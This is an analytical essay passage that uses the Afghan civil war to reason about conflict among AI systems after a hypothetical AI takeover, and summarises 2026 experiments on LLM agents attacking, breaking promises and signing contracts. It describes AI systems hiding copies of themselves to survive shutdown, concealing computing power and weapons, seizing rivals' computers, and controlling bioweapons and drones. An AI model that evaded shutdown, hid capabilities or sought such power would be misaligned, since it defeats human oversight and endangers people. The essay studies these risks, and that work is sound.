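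But victors who can divide most of the prize may still fight over one part of it. They might fight over the factories that make advanced chips, or over control of the enforcer, because whoever held either might soon be strong enough to take everyone else's share. The Afghan parties likewise had their own territory outside Kabul and still fought for the capital.

**Patrons.** Foreign resupply helped prolong the Afghan war, but if AI systems had already taken over the world, no foreign state would be left to resupply a defeated one. Before a takeover, governments could act as patrons. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 recovers from two shutdowns because other countries give it computers and access to weapons. A system could also hide copies of itself and return later without anyone's help. Hekmatyar needed a base at Charasiab and a supply route to recover from his defeats, but a hidden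 copy might need only a computer and electricity.

Afghan commanders had their own followers and could take them to another party for money or safety. Identical copies of one AI system would have less reason to desert, because they would share a goal. A rival might still capture and retrain some of them, and copies that developers had altered might have different goals. Desertion is therefore less likely than it was in Afghanistan if each side consists of close copies, but it may be as likely if each side is a loose group of different systems.

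Whole parties can change alliances even if none of their members desert. Christia's theory predicts that they will when a strong partner threatens to dominate the peace, and it doesn't depend on the parties being human. It does require at least three parties, because two surviving AI systems could fight or share, but neither could look for a new ally. With three or more, a common successor would have to satisfy every combination of systems that might do better by leaving.

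Uncertainty about their relative strength let Hekmatyar and Massoud each expect to win in 1992. AI systems might judge their relative strength better by counting computers, running simulations and perhaps inspecting each other's code. But reading a modern AI system's goals from its code is far beyond present methods, and a system would have good reason to conceal an unexpected weapon. Computing power can also be hidden, and in the treaty scenario intelligence agencies can only hope that the undeclared share stays below 5 per cent of the total.

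Even if the systems knew the current balance of power perfectly, they might still fight. If one improved much faster than the others, the others would know it was becoming dangerous and might attack while they still could. This would be the commitment problem again, which better information would make clearer but not solve.

### A short war or a long one

Even if enough of the causes of the Afghan war applied to AI systems to make war among them likely, that war might not be long. Fighting in Afghanistan continued after Massoud won the first battle for Kabul because Hekmatyar still had an army outside the city.

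A successful attack on an AI system might leave it with nothing comparable. If one system could take over its rival's computers before the rival responded, the war might last minutes. Some writers imagine a conflict of hacking and propaganda in which the losing system surrenders as soon as it sees that it cannot win, and keeps a small share of the future. This scenario is speculative, but it shows that the length of the war in Kabul can predict little about the length of a war among AI systems.

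The advantage that shortens a war also makes starting one more tempting. In the battle royale's example, a two-point penalty is enough to deter an attack on a waiting opponent. If a more decisive attack raised the attacker's chance of winning to 80 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 30 points. AI systems with powerful first-strike weapons might therefore fight more often and more briefly than the Afghan parties did. Hiding copies in many places would have the opposite effect, since an attacker couldn't find them all in a single attack.

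Agent-4 and Deep-2 prepare biological weapons and gain control of drones and missiles, so a war of a few days between systems like them could kill far more people than four years of fighting in Kabul did. The death toll would also depend on how humans lost. Najibullah's army broke up without a decisive battle and left its arsenal to the factions. A sudden collapse of human control, of the kind Christiano describes, could similarly leave the world's weapons intact for the AI systems to use against each other.

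### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test parts of these arguments on language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a game that ranks outcomes in the same order as the battle royale. The best outcome for a player is to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst is to hold back while the other side attacks. In each round every agent chose whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played 20 games under each of four conditions, 320 in all.

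| Condition | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65.0% | 49.4% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% | 62.1% |
| Two agents who knew there were ten rounds | 100% | 82.5% |
| Two agents who could exchange messages | 42.5% | 25.6% |

The last column, derived from Chupilkin's counts of attackers, shows that individual agents attacked more often when there was a third agent. Adding a potential attacker makes war more likely even if each agent attacks at the same rate, but that alone doesn't explain the rise in wars. This fits the expectation that a contest with more rivals is less stable, although three agents are too few to show what would happen with the seven or more parties of the Afghan war.

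Allowing agents to exchange messages reduced attacks by about half, even though no agent had to keep its word. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack. The Afghan leaders also talked constantly and signed one ceasefire after another but kept fighting, so communication alone is unlikely to prevent conflict once the parties have learned to distrust each other's promises.

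The differences between models were as large as those between conditions. 96.3 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war, but only 32.5 per cent of Sonnet's did, and Sonnet never went to war in the basic game or when it could send messages. Yet every model went to war every time it knew when the game would end. An agent that expects to attack in the last round has no reason to trust its opponent in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Rabbani's rivals had a related problem in 1992, because they could not be sure what he would do when his term ended.

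Chupilkin's results are also some evidence that Ruthenis's argument about cooperation between similar reasoners doesn't apply to present models. The agents in each game ran on the same model, but copies of GPT-5 fought each other in almost every game. In the basic game, nearly half of the wars began with only one agent attacking, so even copies of one model often made different choices. The results are much weaker evidence about far more capable systems that know they are dealing with a near-copy. The game also stopped at the first attack, so it cannot show how long a war would last or how much it would destroy.

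*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on promises and enforcement. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One began with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one needed help. An agent earned 20 points for reaching the goal and five for each chip left over. It could promise to supply chips for some of its partner's later steps, but could break the promise when those steps came.

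Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, agents failed to honour 32 per cent of their promises on average, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models. When Wyse and colleagues let the agents negotiate a contract that a computer program carried out, their combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

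On boards where only one agent could reach the goal alone, the weaker agent's average score rose by 68 per cent under these contracts, while the stronger agent's score did not change significantly. An enforcer might similarly have protected Wahdat or Junbish in Kabul, without much loss to Massoud if he meant to keep his promises anyway.

The form of the contract also mattered, and one in ordinary language could leave both agents worse off than no contract. On boards where both agents needed help, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with a contract in computer code, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. For the ordinary-language contracts, another AI model read the agents' negotiations and decided which moves the agreement covered. Agents seem to have relied too much on these agreements and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

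These contracts worked because the experimenters supplied an enforcer that neither agent could attack or bribe. The AI systems in the takeover scenarios would have to create one themselves. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently, though not necessarily better. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the collective result worse when resources are scarce.

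Neither Chupilkin nor Wyse and colleagues had agents defeat a common enemy and then divide what they had won. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) uses a game that is closer to that division. Two players share a prize if both choose to split it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. But the players have no earlier alliance, and the loser has no army to contest the result. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), there has also been little work on how such agents form alliances, so Christia's predictions about changing sides remain largely untested on AI agents.

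Redwood Research discusses the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face in connection with unsanctioned coordination among AI agents. The attack shows that agents can act together, but it does not show how rivals would divide the gains.

### What it would mean for humans

In the original battle royale, the AI systems turn on each other after humans are dead, so the war doesn't affect people. It would affect them if they survived the takeover and lived among the computers, factories and power stations that the victors were fighting over.

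Most people in Kabul belonged to no armed group and had no say in the accords, and humans could be in a similar position in this respect during a conflict among AI systems. Many Kabul residents died because a faction was shelling their district, whether or not it wanted to kill them in particular. AI systems indifferent to humans could also kill people while fighting each other.

Kabul's factions also abducted civilians for ransom and forced labour. AI systems with their own robots might have no use for human captives, but they would also not need human recruits or taxpayers. The Afghan parties needed both, so they had at least some reason to protect their own communities. Kabul's residents could sometimes escape to Jalalabad or Pakistan, and foreign doctors treated some of the wounded. After a worldwide takeover, there might be no comparable refuge or outside help.

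People might try to gain protection by siding with one AI system against another. A reader who disagreed with Ruthenis pointed out that some Native American peoples fared much better than others under colonisation, and thought this was probably partly due to their choice of European allies. In Kabul, such choices were dangerous even for people with an army. Mazari had one, and his deal with the Taliban led to his death. Humans who had just lost everything would have much less to offer an ally than he did.

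Humans would have more to gain from a quarrel among AI systems if it broke out before the systems defeated them. Rivalry among the mujahideen helped Najibullah hold Kabul for three years after the Soviet army left. After he fell, their rivalry did nothing to restore him to power, and the Taliban killed him when they took the city.
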